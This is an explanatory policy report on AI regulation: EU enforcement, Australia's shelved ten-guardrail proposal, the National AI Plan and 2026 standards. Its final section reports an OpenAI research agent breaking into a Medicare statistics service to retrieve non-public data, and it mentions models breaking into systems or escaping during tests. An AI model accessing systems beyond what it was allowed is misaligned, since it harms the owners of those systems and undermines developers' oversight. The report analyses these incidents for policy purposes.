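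An open letter from Pour Demain and other groups, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed, makes this its main argument for more capacity. The signatories want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about training compute and test results independently. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

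### Pressure from Washington and the industry

Enforcing the Act mostly means confronting American companies, and the US government opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation. President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Virkkunen has replied that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs, and that the EU will keep enforcing its rules. But the New York Times found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because doing so could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. It also found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

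This is evidence of pressure on EU policy in general, but it does not show that the US government has delayed a particular case. American authorities are also investigating. On 14 October, the day Euronews reported the AI Office's requests, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, EU officials hoped that an agreement on global rules had become more likely.

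The industry is divided too. Meta still rejects the Code of Practice, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have supported his idea, and von der Leyen responded by promising to bring the leading developers together to discuss it. Such talks could produce useful promises, but Article 93 already lets the Commission make a company's promises binding, and the Commission has not yet announced any binding commitments.

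## Australia's 2024 proposal: ten guardrails and a category for general-purpose models

The EU has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. In September 2024 the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed a single set of ten duties, or "guardrails", for both. The government set them aside in 2025 without legislating, but the consultation drew detailed arguments about whether one law can suit both the developer of a model and a hospital that uses it.

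An expert group that the government had appointed earlier in 2024 led the work, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024). Three of the group's members came from that research centre. The public had four weeks to comment, until 4 October. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October.

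### High-risk because of a known use

The department's first category covered AI with known or foreseeable uses. A company would decide for itself whether a use was high-risk by weighing six principles together:

- the risk to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations;
- the risk to a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- the risk of adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person;
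- the risk to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the risk to the economy, society, environment or rule of law;
- the severity and extent of all these effects.

The triage assistant would almost certainly qualify. A bad ranking can injure a patient, and an assistant that underrated women's chest pain would also discriminate by sex. The department gave a similar example, an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so they received too little treatment.

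When judging severity, a company could consider how well it had already reduced the risk. It might therefore argue that its own safeguards made its product low-risk, and so avoid the guardrails that would have checked those safeguards. The European Commission does not allow this argument for models with systemic risk.

The department preferred principles to a list like the EU's Annex III because a list can catch harmless uses, but it asked for views on both. In its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Reserve Bank of Australia objected that the principles could do the same. The bank could not tell whether a model that supplied one of many inputs to an economic forecast would be high-risk.

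The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wanted a much narrower definition. Its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) proposed combining principles with a short list, and treating AI as high-risk only where it posed a clear and imminent threat of harm. Its examples included social scoring to deny people services, and predictive policing based solely on profiling. These closely resemble practices that the EU bans, so a list limited to them would leave out ordinary high-risk uses such as hiring and triage. A test of imminent harm would also work poorly for discrimination, because a biased hiring tool can shut people out of work over thousands of decisions without putting anyone in immediate danger.

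The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, made a stronger objection. Its *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) recommends comparing the risk of using AI with the risk of doing without it. A rural hospital short of nurses, for example, might rank patients more safely with an imperfect assistant than with none. That is a sensible way to judge a product, but somebody still has to measure how often the assistant makes mistakes, and the guardrails would have required that measurement.

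### High-risk because nobody can foresee every use

The second category covered general-purpose models, whatever their use. The department defined a general-purpose model as one that people can use, or adapt for use, "for a variety of purposes", either directly or inside other systems. It took most of this wording from a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

The department treated these models as high-risk because they can be used in settings their developers never designed them for, so nobody can list all the risks in advance. Training with more data and computing power can also produce abilities the developer did not expect, and harm can then spread quickly through many products. The department noted that governments already take precautions under this kind of uncertainty when they regulate medicines and chemicals.

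The proposal was inconsistent about how many models the general-purpose category should cover. It first limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but later proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The government then asked the public whether the guardrails should cover all of them and, if not, how to identify the high-risk ones. The possible indicators were the six principles, a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS (the lower figure is the EU's), advice from a scientific panel or the government, or something else. The department's glossary defined FLOPS as operations per second, although both thresholds are totals for a whole training run.

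Covering every general-purpose model would have made Australia stricter than the EU. The developer of a small model behind a customer-service chatbot has documentation and copyright duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the Australian proposal, the developer might also have had to manage risks, test the model and put it through a conformity assessment. This was hard to reconcile with the department's aim of keeping compliance costs down by aligning with other countries, though the department asked whether some models should face fewer guardrails.

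The department made the clearest case for covering all general-purpose models. The consumer group CHOICE supported broad coverage, but its *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) and the summary published with it do not make clear which models it meant. In the summary, CHOICE asked for guardrails on "all aspects of the AI supply chain", which would cover every kind of company but not necessarily every model.

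The AIIA opposed covering all models by default, and gave customer-service chatbots and small language models in non-critical products as examples of low-risk uses. The Reserve Bank of Australia showed that the definition could cover even narrow tools, such as a simple statistical model that classifies flowers. Someone could redesign that model to classify trees, and if redesigning counts as adapting, the model has a variety of purposes and is therefore general-purpose. The EU avoids this problem by requiring a model to perform a wide range of tasks competently.

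The narrower version of the category fits the department's reasoning better. Any general-purpose model can have unexpected uses, but the danger of acting too late is greatest with the most capable ones. Identifying those models is the harder problem. The AIIA objected that the EU's compute threshold equates computing power with risk and may soon be obsolete. That is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but a threshold can still be used to select models for closer examination.

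To keep any definition current, the academics Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) suggested that Parliament pass an AI Act and that the government issue binding rules specifying which general-purpose systems were high-risk. The government could update these rules without amending the Act, but Parliament could reject them. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (2024) had no settled view on how to regulate general-purpose models, even though its co-director, Edward Santow, sat on the government's expert group.

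### What each guardrail would require

The department divided the duties between developers and deployers, according to who had the necessary information and could change the system. It defined developers as those who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications, and deployers as those who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service.

| Guardrail | Developer | Deployer |
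|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish governance policies, staff roles and a compliance strategy | Publish its own process, including who oversees the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks, including those inherent in a general-purpose model | Follow the developer's instructions and manage the risks of its own use |
| 3. Data and security | Check the quality and origin of training data, and store it securely | Do the same for any data it adds |
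| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test performance, look for dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models, and improve the system after release | Watch for new risks in use |
| 5. Human oversight | Build the system so that people can understand it and intervene | Train the people who oversee it |
| 6. Informing people | Build in ways to label AI-generated content, where feasible | Tell people when AI is involved in decisions about them or when they are dealing with AI, and label content |
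| 7. Complaints | No separate duty | Let people challenge decisions and complain |
| 8. Sharing information | Explain the system's data sources, abilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
| 9. Records | Keep technical records of data, design, training and testing | Keep records of how it uses the system |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before deployment | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or changing the system |

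Guardrail 3 would also ban illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, from training data. Guardrail 6 would require only "best efforts" at labelling AI-generated content, because watermarks and similar methods still have technical weaknesses. The developer, an outside body or a regulator could carry out the assessment under guardrail 10.

Guardrail 9 would also require anyone training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities" to tell the Australian government about the training run. A compute threshold would have been easier to follow, because developers do not anticipate emergent capabilities and so could not be sure before training whether the duty applied.

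The Human Technology Institute wanted two more guardrails. One would require a plan for safely retiring a system, which would help a hospital if a developer withdrew the model behind its triage assistant. The other would require consultation with the people a system affects. The government included this in its Voluntary AI Safety Standard, published alongside the proposal, but left it out of the ten mandatory guardrails.

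### The triage assistant under the guardrails

In the triage example, the company that trained the model is a developer and the hospital is a deployer. The software company is both, because it combines a model with an application and supplies the product. The Australian term "deployer" is therefore broader than the EU's, which covers only organisations that use a system.

The model's developer could meet some of the guardrails without knowing about the hospital. It could publish its governance policies, protect its data, look for dangerous capabilities in the model and keep technical records. It could also tell the software company what the model generally does well and badly.

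The rest of guardrail 3 would have been harder to meet, because it required training data to be representative and fit for purpose. A large collection of ordinary text may contain few accounts of how heart attacks feel to women, and a developer that didn't have triage in mind would have no particular reason to check. Even so, the guardrail would have made the model's developer partly responsible for data quality, which the EU's Article 53 does not do.

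Guardrail 2 would make the developer address the risks of every customer use it could foresee, while each customer would assess the risks of its own use. A developer can foresee that somebody will use its model to rank patients, but not the conditions in a particular emergency department.

Testing under guardrail 4 has the same problem, because developers would have to measure performance against the model's intended purposes, and a general-purpose model has many. A developer could measure how often the model misjudged symptoms, but could not determine whether a given hospital could tolerate that error rate.

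The Human Technology Institute proposed that developers test a system for the general settings they designed it for, then publish performance guarantees and terms of use. Customers who kept to the terms could rely on the guarantees, and anyone else would do their own testing. The software company would then know exactly which tests it had to run itself. But a developer could avoid most of the work on medical uses by excluding medicine from its terms.

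Under guardrail 5, the software company could build a button that lets nurses override a ranking, and the hospital could train nurses to use it, but the model's developer could do neither. The hospital would also have to tell patients that AI helped set the order of the queue and give them a way to complain. A complaint would usually come too late to shorten that patient's wait, but several similar complaints could reveal a pattern.

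If the hospital or the software company noticed that women were waiting longer, it would have to tell the developer. The developer would then have a continuing duty to improve its system in response, "where appropriate". This is a strength of the proposal, because only the developer can correct the fault at its source. However, the department did not specify how quickly the developer would have to act, or whether it could be required to retrain a model because of one customer's findings.

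These problems would all affect the conformity assessment. An assessor could examine the finished triage assistant, but a developer seeking approval for the model alone would have to show that it had managed risks and tested performance for uses it did not know about. The Human Technology Institute recommended that the law require only "reasonable steps" to comply. A developer could then pass by showing that it had tested for the uses it could foresee and disclosed the limits of those tests.

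### Three ways to legislate

The department acknowledged that most highly capable general-purpose models come from other countries. It offered three options for writing the guardrails into law, but did not explain how an Australian regulator would enforce them against a developer with no presence in Australia.

The first option was to add guardrails to existing laws, one sector at a time. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medical devices, could add them to its rules on medical software. Device law already allows checks before sale, but many other laws do not, so pre-release guardrails would be possible only in some sectors. A foreign model developer would be largely unaffected, because many existing laws regulate businesses that use AI, not those that develop it. Australian customers might ask the developer for more information, but it could refuse.

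The second option was a framework law, which would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once for the whole economy. The definitions would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce the guardrails with their existing penalties. A foreign developer would face consistent terms across sectors. But the department warned that the guardrails might still not cover developers, because the framework would apply only as far as the laws that referred to it.

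The third option was a single AI Act, enforced by an independent regulator. It would bind developers directly and could impose duties before they released a model. A foreign developer that sold access to its model in Australia would probably have to comply or risk losing that market. This would depend on how Parliament defined the Act's reach. The regulator would have less leverage over a foreign company that offered its model as a free download and had no Australian business.

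The Act could also exempt products that other laws already covered well, including medical devices. The TGA might then continue to regulate the triage assistant while the AI regulator supervised the model inside it, a division similar to the EU's.

CHOICE favoured a single Act, with a commissioner to enforce it. Per Capita, a think tank, agreed in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) and also wanted a specific list of high-risk activities. The OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, preferred the framework law because a new AI regulator could duplicate the work of existing ones and cause confusion. The OAIC had an interest in the outcome as an existing regulator, but the department had also listed duplication as a risk. The Human Technology Institute thought either of these options could work if Parliament drafted it carefully.

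The Productivity Commission rejected a single Act, arguing that courts would take years to settle what a new law meant, while businesses already understood the existing laws. It said the government should first give regulators enough money and staff to enforce the existing laws. Better funding would help regulators that already had the necessary powers, but it would not help the TGA supervise a model developer that device law did not cover.

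The AIIA also opposed a single Act and accepted the framework law only if it was narrow and left the details to technical standards. It warned that strict European rules on AI and product liability could together expose companies to more lawsuits.

### Whether one list suits every company

*Mandatory Guardrails*, which summarises a submission supporting the government's general direction, argues that a single set of guardrails for all models, systems and companies would probably cause "overregulation, underregulation, or both". Brooks (2024), in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, also opposes a uniform approach and wants duties tailored to specific AI systems.

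The guardrails could have had both effects. The developer of a small customer-service model might have needed a conformity assessment even though the model's failures would do little harm. The developer of one of the world's most capable models would have had to look for dangerous abilities, but no guardrail set a level of danger at which the developer would have to withhold the model. The department suggested only that some risks might be severe enough for a company to reconsider releasing its model.

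The department replied that the guardrails would need to reflect each system's risks and each company's role, and it asked how to adapt them for lower-risk models. It agreed with its critics that duties should vary but had not yet worked out how, so companies could not tell from the ten guardrails what they would have to do.

The AIIA proposed a clearer division, with separate duties for developers of models, developers of applications and deployers. These three roles would suit the triage example better than the department's two, because the software company is in a different position from both the model's developer and the hospital. But the AIIA wanted to introduce this division after trials and rely on contracts until then, which would leave small software companies in the same weak bargaining position as in the EU.

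### Whether existing law is enough

The Productivity Commission came closest to arguing that Australia did not need new law. It wanted the government to check first whether existing rules covered a risk, then whether amending them would fill any gap. The government should consider new rules only after that, and only if the benefits outweighed the costs. For general-purpose models, the Commission recommended waiting to see what harm emerged, because rules written for hypothetical dangers might miss the real ones or prevent useful products.

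The department's main reply was that existing laws mostly deal with harm after it occurs and often do not cover the company that trained the model. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) called the department's paper "thoughtfully prepared" and noted its premise that current law might not provide adequate remedies for some harms.

Waiting also left Australia without general safety duties for developers of general-purpose models when, in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The ten guardrails might not have prevented these incidents, though. Guardrail 4 would have required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, but did not specify how to contain a model during the tests.

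Other critics objected to regulating developers for what their customers might do. The Menzies Research Centre's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) compared this to banning fast cars because drivers might speed. The analogy is weak, because the guardrails would not have banned models, and carmakers already have to meet safety standards before they sell a car. The Human Technology Institute used cars to argue the opposite, that developers should be regulated, pointing out that manufacturers must keep dealing with safety problems after a sale. But the Menzies Research Centre was right that a duty to address every foreseeable use of a general-purpose model could be enormous, so the department would have needed to specify how much work was enough.

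Industry groups mostly asked for targeted rules. FinTech Australia's *Mandatory Guardrails For AI In High-Risk Settings Proposals Paper Submission* called for guardrails that filled gaps in existing laws without duplicating them. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to Australia’s Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, wanted the government to set goals for each sector first. Sector goals work for a triage assistant, because health regulators can decide what safe triage requires, but they work less well for the underlying model, which is not confined to one sector.

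### Audits and training data

The AIIA and the Human Technology Institute agreed that nobody yet had a reliable, widely accepted way to audit AI, but they disagreed about who should assess it. The AIIA wanted capable companies to assess themselves, because compulsory outside audits could delay products without proving much. The institute thought self-assessment alone would be inadequate and suggested that outside auditors assess most high-risk systems and a regulator assess the most dangerous ones.

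The institute also described a rushed audit rule that worked badly. A 2021 New York City law required bias audits of hiring algorithms, but some companies sidestepped it or did not publish poor results. This supports the AIIA's warning about untested audits, but it is also a reason to doubt self-assessment, because companies that hide poor audit results may not assess themselves frankly.

The two organisations also disagreed about training data. The AIIA argued that disclosing datasets would reveal trade secrets without showing whether a model worked for a particular purpose, and that testing outputs was more useful. This is largely right for the triage assistant, but output tests do not show whether a developer obtained its training data lawfully.

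The Human Technology Institute cited Clearview AI, which collected people's images from the internet without consent to build a facial recognition tool. Australia's Information Commissioner found that the company had breached privacy law, and that the Australian Federal Police were responsible for their own use of the tool. A deployer may therefore need to know how a developer obtained its data even if the product works well. Guardrail 8 would have let developers protect trade secrets when they shared this information with customers, whereas guardrail 3 would have required them to disclose data sources but did not specify the recipients.

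### Following other countries or leading them

The Productivity Commission wanted Australia to be a "regulation-taker", adopting international rules on general-purpose models unless it had a distinctive need. Australia imports much of its technology, and the Commission expected unusual local rules to hurt small businesses most. *Mandatory Guardrails* argues that Australia should be "courageous" and use its own laws to influence how AI companies behave worldwide.

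The Commission's argument is strongest against duties that exist nowhere else, because they might lead a foreign developer to sell its newest models in Australia later or not at all. It is weaker where a developer already does the same work for another government. A company that documents its model for European customers could give Australian customers much the same information at little extra cost. But a conformity assessment for the model itself would be a new burden, because the EU requires one only for high-risk systems.

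## Why Australia set the guardrails aside, and what replaced them

In January 2025 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, said mandatory rules for AI were in the final stages of development, as an interviewer later reminded his successor, Tim Ayres. By December the government had put the ten guardrails on hold and chosen to rely on existing laws. In the triage example, those laws cover the hospital and the software company much better than the model's developer. In July 2026 the government announced mandatory standards after all, but the first ones dealt with data centres and copyright.

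### The Productivity Commission's advice

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission recommended pausing work on the guardrails and reviewing current law for gaps, according to Capital Brief. The commission released its final report on 19 December, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, but the government had already changed course by then.

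The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), argues that AI mostly makes existing harms easier to cause or more common. An employer can discriminate against job applicants with or without software, so a law against discrimination stays useful when the technology changes, while a law about AI would miss discrimination by other means. The Commission's model for a technology-neutral law is a 2024 amendment to the criminal code that bans sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake and however they were made.

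As in its 2024 advice, the Commission wants the government to look for gaps in existing law before writing new rules. Each regulator would carry out a "gap analysis" of how people use AI in its field and how much risk AI adds. If the law needs to change, the Commission prefers changes that don't mention AI, with AI-specific rules as a last resort.

The Commission objected that the guardrails did not account for existing law, and that their general-purpose category could capture common tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It also opposed regulating processes, such as testing and risk management, because following a process does not directly prevent harm. Medical device makers already faced similar requirements, so the guardrails could add costs without making patients safer.

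The duplication argument is strong for the triage assistant but weak for the model inside it, because device law does not normally cover the model's developer. The Commission itself also accepts an exception to the objection to regulating processes. Australia requires vehicle models to meet design rules before anyone can import them, because general laws would not adequately prevent harm from defective designs. A general-purpose model raises a similar problem, since a defect in it can carry over to every product built on it.

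The Human Technology Institute had suggested doing a quick gap analysis while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission replied that this would mean designing the guardrails without knowing how they fitted with other laws. That concern is fair, but the government also chose to rely on existing law before the reviews were complete. In its final report, the Commission was still urging agencies that had not started a review to begin immediately.

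### Where the A$116 billion comes from

The Commission estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to Australia's GDP over the next decade. It first estimated the gain in multifactor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, by multiplying the share of economic activity that AI affects by the average improvement in that activity. For this it used the economist Daron Acemoglu's cautious estimate for the United States, with two of his assumptions changed.

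| | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Average productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain for the whole economy over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The 70% is the average of 50% for AI that a firm builds for itself and 90% for ready-made products. The 16.4% is also an average. Acemoglu assumed that AI saves 21.5% of labour but no capital, which gives a total saving of about 11.4% if labour's share of Australian income is 53%. The Commission assumed that in half of cases AI also saves equipment and office space, which raises the total saving in those cases to 21.5%.

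Dividing 2.3% by labour's share gives a 4.3% rise in output per worker, worth A$116 billion, or about A$4,400 per person. That amount is roughly 4.3% of a single year's GDP, so it is an increase in annual output, not a total over ten years. Most of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from the assumption about adoption. The Commission stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and other studies put the productivity gain between 0.5% and 13%.

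The A$116 billion is the estimated effect of AI as a whole, not the cost of the guardrails. The Commission says it could not directly estimate the effect of changing AI policy. Under its formula, each percentage point that regulation cut from the 70% adoption rate would cost about A$1.7 billion a year, but the Commission did not estimate how many points the guardrails would have cut.

The Productivity Commission's closest evidence is from the EU's data-protection law. After that law took effect, European firms reduced their data storage by 26% relative to American ones, and one study found that half as many new apps entered the market. The Commission admits that most of this evidence is short-term. The comparison is also loose, because data-protection law applies to almost any company that handles personal information, whereas the guardrails would have covered high-risk uses and general-purpose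 models.

Businesses also told the Commission that uncertainty was holding them back. The AIIA described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment, and the accounting-software company MYOB wanted to know when rules might arrive and who in the supply chain would be liable. Shelving the guardrails did not end that uncertainty, because the government returned to regulation seven months later.

### The National AI Plan

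The government published its new policy, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), on 2 December 2025. Under the plan, existing laws remain the basis for dealing with AI, and each regulator stays responsible for its own field. The plan does not discuss the guardrails, but it keeps the option of further regulation open. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reported that the guardrails had been paused. The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the move "a major reversal" and took the plan as confirmation that Australia would not introduce them.

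Businesses still had voluntary advice. On 21 October the National AI Centre, a government body that helps organisations adopt AI, had released its Guidance for AI Adoption, which condensed the voluntary version of the guardrails into six practices and added templates that a small company could adapt. The software company in the triage example could follow this guidance but would face no penalty for ignoring it.

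The plan's main new institution was the Australian AI Safety Institute, which ministers had announced on 25 November. It would test advanced models, monitor risks and advise regulators. The plan gives it work on both "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build and train models, and "downstream" harms to people affected by finished systems.

The plan does not mention any power for the institute to demand documents, inspect a model or impose a fine. The institute would therefore depend on developers' cooperation for access to models. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic*, for example, the two sides say they "intend to cooperate", including through technical exchanges with the institute. If the institute found that a model rated women's chest pain as less urgent, it could warn the TGA, the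 medical-device regulator, which could act against the triage assistant. But the plan gives neither body a way to make the developer correct the model.

The institute also had a small budget. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) puts it at A$29.9 million, while the ADM+S Centre gives A$29.4 million over four years. Either figure is about A$7.4 million a year, compared with about A$11 million a year for Singapore's institute. The UK allocated about A$460 million to its own institute in its 2025 spending review. The Australian institute was due to start in early 2026, but on 25 May the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described it as "currently being established".

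### Which laws reach the triage assistant

The argument for relying on existing law is that regulators already know their fields and have powers they can use now. In the triage example, the laws the government relied on cover the three organisations unevenly.

| Law | Hospital | Software company | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic goods | Mainly if it makes or alters a device | Yes, if the assistant is a medical device | Usually not |
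| Consumer | Possibly | Yes, if the product is defective | Unclear |
| Privacy | Yes, under federal or state rules | Yes, if it handles patient records | Only for its own handling of personal information |
| Workplace safety | Yes | Unclear | Unlikely |

Therapeutic goods law does the most to protect people before they are harmed. An assistant that weighs symptoms is probably medical-device software, so its maker would have to meet the requirements of the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). The TGA reviewed its legislation in 2025 and found it "largely appropriate" for AI. But device law applies to products that their makers intend for medical use, and general-purpose models usually have no such stated purpose. A chatbot whose maker forbids medical use would probably also fall outside the law, even if nurses used it to rank patients.

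Under consumer law, people harmed by a defective product can seek compensation from its manufacturer. The Treasury's review found that Australians have the same protections for AI products as for other goods, but that the definition of "manufacturer" might need amending to clarify the responsibilities of each business in an AI supply chain. The TGA's review raised the same problem with its own legislation. If a patient had a heart attack while waiting, the software company would be the obvious manufacturer to sue, but it would be debatable whether the model's developer was also a manufacturer.

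Even with a clearer definition, the patient would have to show what caused the delay. The fault could lie in the model, in the software company's instructions to it, or in a nurse's decision to accept the ranking. The Productivity Commission acknowledged that AI's opacity can make causation harder to prove. The ADM+S Centre argued in its submission that complex supply chains make existing laws extremely difficult to apply, and that Australia therefore needs an overarching AI law. The Commission considered such a law too rigid, because some existing laws have no liability problem and the guardrails would not solve all the problems in others.

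Privacy law can apply directly to a developer, as the Information Commissioner showed in the Clearview AI case, but that case was about how the company collected people's images. A developer could obtain all its data lawfully and still produce a model that misjudges women's symptoms.

Workplace law applies mainly to the hospital, which must protect its staff and others affected by its work. Where the national Fair Work Act applies, the hospital must also consult employees about major changes likely to affect them significantly. Nurses might spot problems with the assistant during that consultation. Unions told the Productivity Commission that these rules are inadequate for AI, but employers disagreed. The hospital also owes its patients a duty of care, whatever software it uses.

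Existing law therefore gives the hospital and the software company good reasons to be careful. But none of the laws in the table clearly requires the model's developer to test for unequal treatment of men and women, or to tell the software company about the model's limitations, whereas the EU's Article 53 requires the developer to document those limitations. Clarifying who counts as a manufacturer could encourage testing by exposing Australian and foreign developers to claims after an injury. In December 2025, however, the Australian government promised only to consult the states and territories on "minor" clarifications.

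### The July 2026 announcements

The government changed direction again on 15 July 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, that the government would create mandatory Australian Standards for AI. He planned to seek state and territory leaders' agreement in August and bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. He also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work, which had until then been divided among ministers. The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes the speech as a significant shift from a policy based on voluntary guidance.

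The first standards would cover large data centres. Their operators would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and supply at least as much energy as they used. They would also have to minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure. Albanese argued that AI companies need land and energy, so Australia could set terms before they built.

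That gives Australia influence over companies that want to build there, but the announced rules cover the building and its resources, regardless of which models run inside it. A foreign developer could run the triage assistant on computers overseas without meeting any of those rules.

The copyright standard concerns the models more directly. Albanese said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI unless the artist controls the use and the price. Developers already need a licence to copy protected work for training in Australia. But the Productivity Commission points out that most training happens abroad, where Australian copyright law does not apply, and that the United States has almost three-quarters of the world's computing capacity for AI. Unless the new law also covers models trained overseas and sold in Australia, it will not bind most of the developers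 whose models Australians use.

It could also conflict with another government aim. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the office is to "unlock AI training in Australia" as well as deliver strong copyright protection. The Productivity Commission had found that copyright rules already made Australia less attractive for training, and recommended watching the market for three years before changing them.

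Albanese proposed no safety duties for general-purpose models, and said the government did not aim to legislate for every possible risk. Safety came up more directly in a list of priorities that ministers published within the following week. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, set out five areas of work:

- a digital duty of care requiring AI companies to design for safety and address potential harm in advance;
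- a second round of privacy reform;
- AI safety in the workplace;
- consumer-law options for problems such as prices set by monitoring shoppers, and AI agents that buy things;
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

Ministers also said that the AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier systems.

The duty of care was the only one of the five that might have applied to model developers in general. Unlike most existing laws, it would apply before harm occurred. But the announcement did not define "AI companies", so it was unclear whether the duty would cover only firms that offer chatbots to the public or also those that supply models to other businesses. Ministers did not mention general-purpose models, a capability threshold or testing before release, and did not say who would enforce the duty. The framework for automated decisions would not have covered the triage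 assistant in a public hospital, because the states and territories run those hospitals. The government did not announce duties specifically for frontier developers until November 2026.

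## The Medicare portal breach and Australia's planned duties for frontier developers

When Albanese announced the AI Standards on 15 July 2026, an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website. He did not know, and apparently neither did OpenAI, which told the government in September. On 10 November the government proposed mandatory safety and security duties for the companies that build the most advanced models, but it has not yet drafted the law.

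### What the agent did

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and has a website for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in late November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so some accounts give the earlier date.

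The direct harm was small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept access. Albanese also said the agent had obtained no personal details. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the data as aggregated and said it later became public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). The incident also involved systems other than the statistics service. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that OpenAI later named four agencies that its models had accessed in June.

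A law that regulates AI by its use would hardly have applied to this incident, because the model was not part of a product and no hospital or software company had chosen to use it. Only OpenAI could have prevented the breach. A law covering only models on the market might not have applied either. The EU already faces this problem with models that escape from tests.

### How the news reached ministers

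Almost twelve weeks passed between the breach and OpenAI's first message to Australia. For the first 54 days, OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it found the activity while reviewing earlier training and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August.

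OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. It said it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but has accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, the company apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, at an address Services Australia keeps for security reports from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security and electronic intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.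 Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the 29 days. The EU's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, for example, starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. The first 54 days were a failure of monitoring, and a strict deadline could give a careless company a reason not to look hard. The nine-day delay inside government was Australia's own problem, and naming one office to receive reports at any hour would do more to shorten it than another duty on developers.

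### The rapid review

On 24 September the government published terms of reference for a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* describe the incident as "mis-aligned activity" by a non-public model during an internet research task. This means the model did something its developer had not intended, without an outside attacker directing it. The reviewers had to consider reporting rules, co-operation with AI companies, the government's own procedures and systems, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate.

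PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate, but that the company has engaged constructively since then. It recognises that developers know more than anyone else about how their models behave, so Australia will always depend partly on what they disclose. It also argues that regulation needs to create incentives for safety as strong as the commercial pressure to build more capable models quickly, with "meaningful consequences" for harmful conduct.

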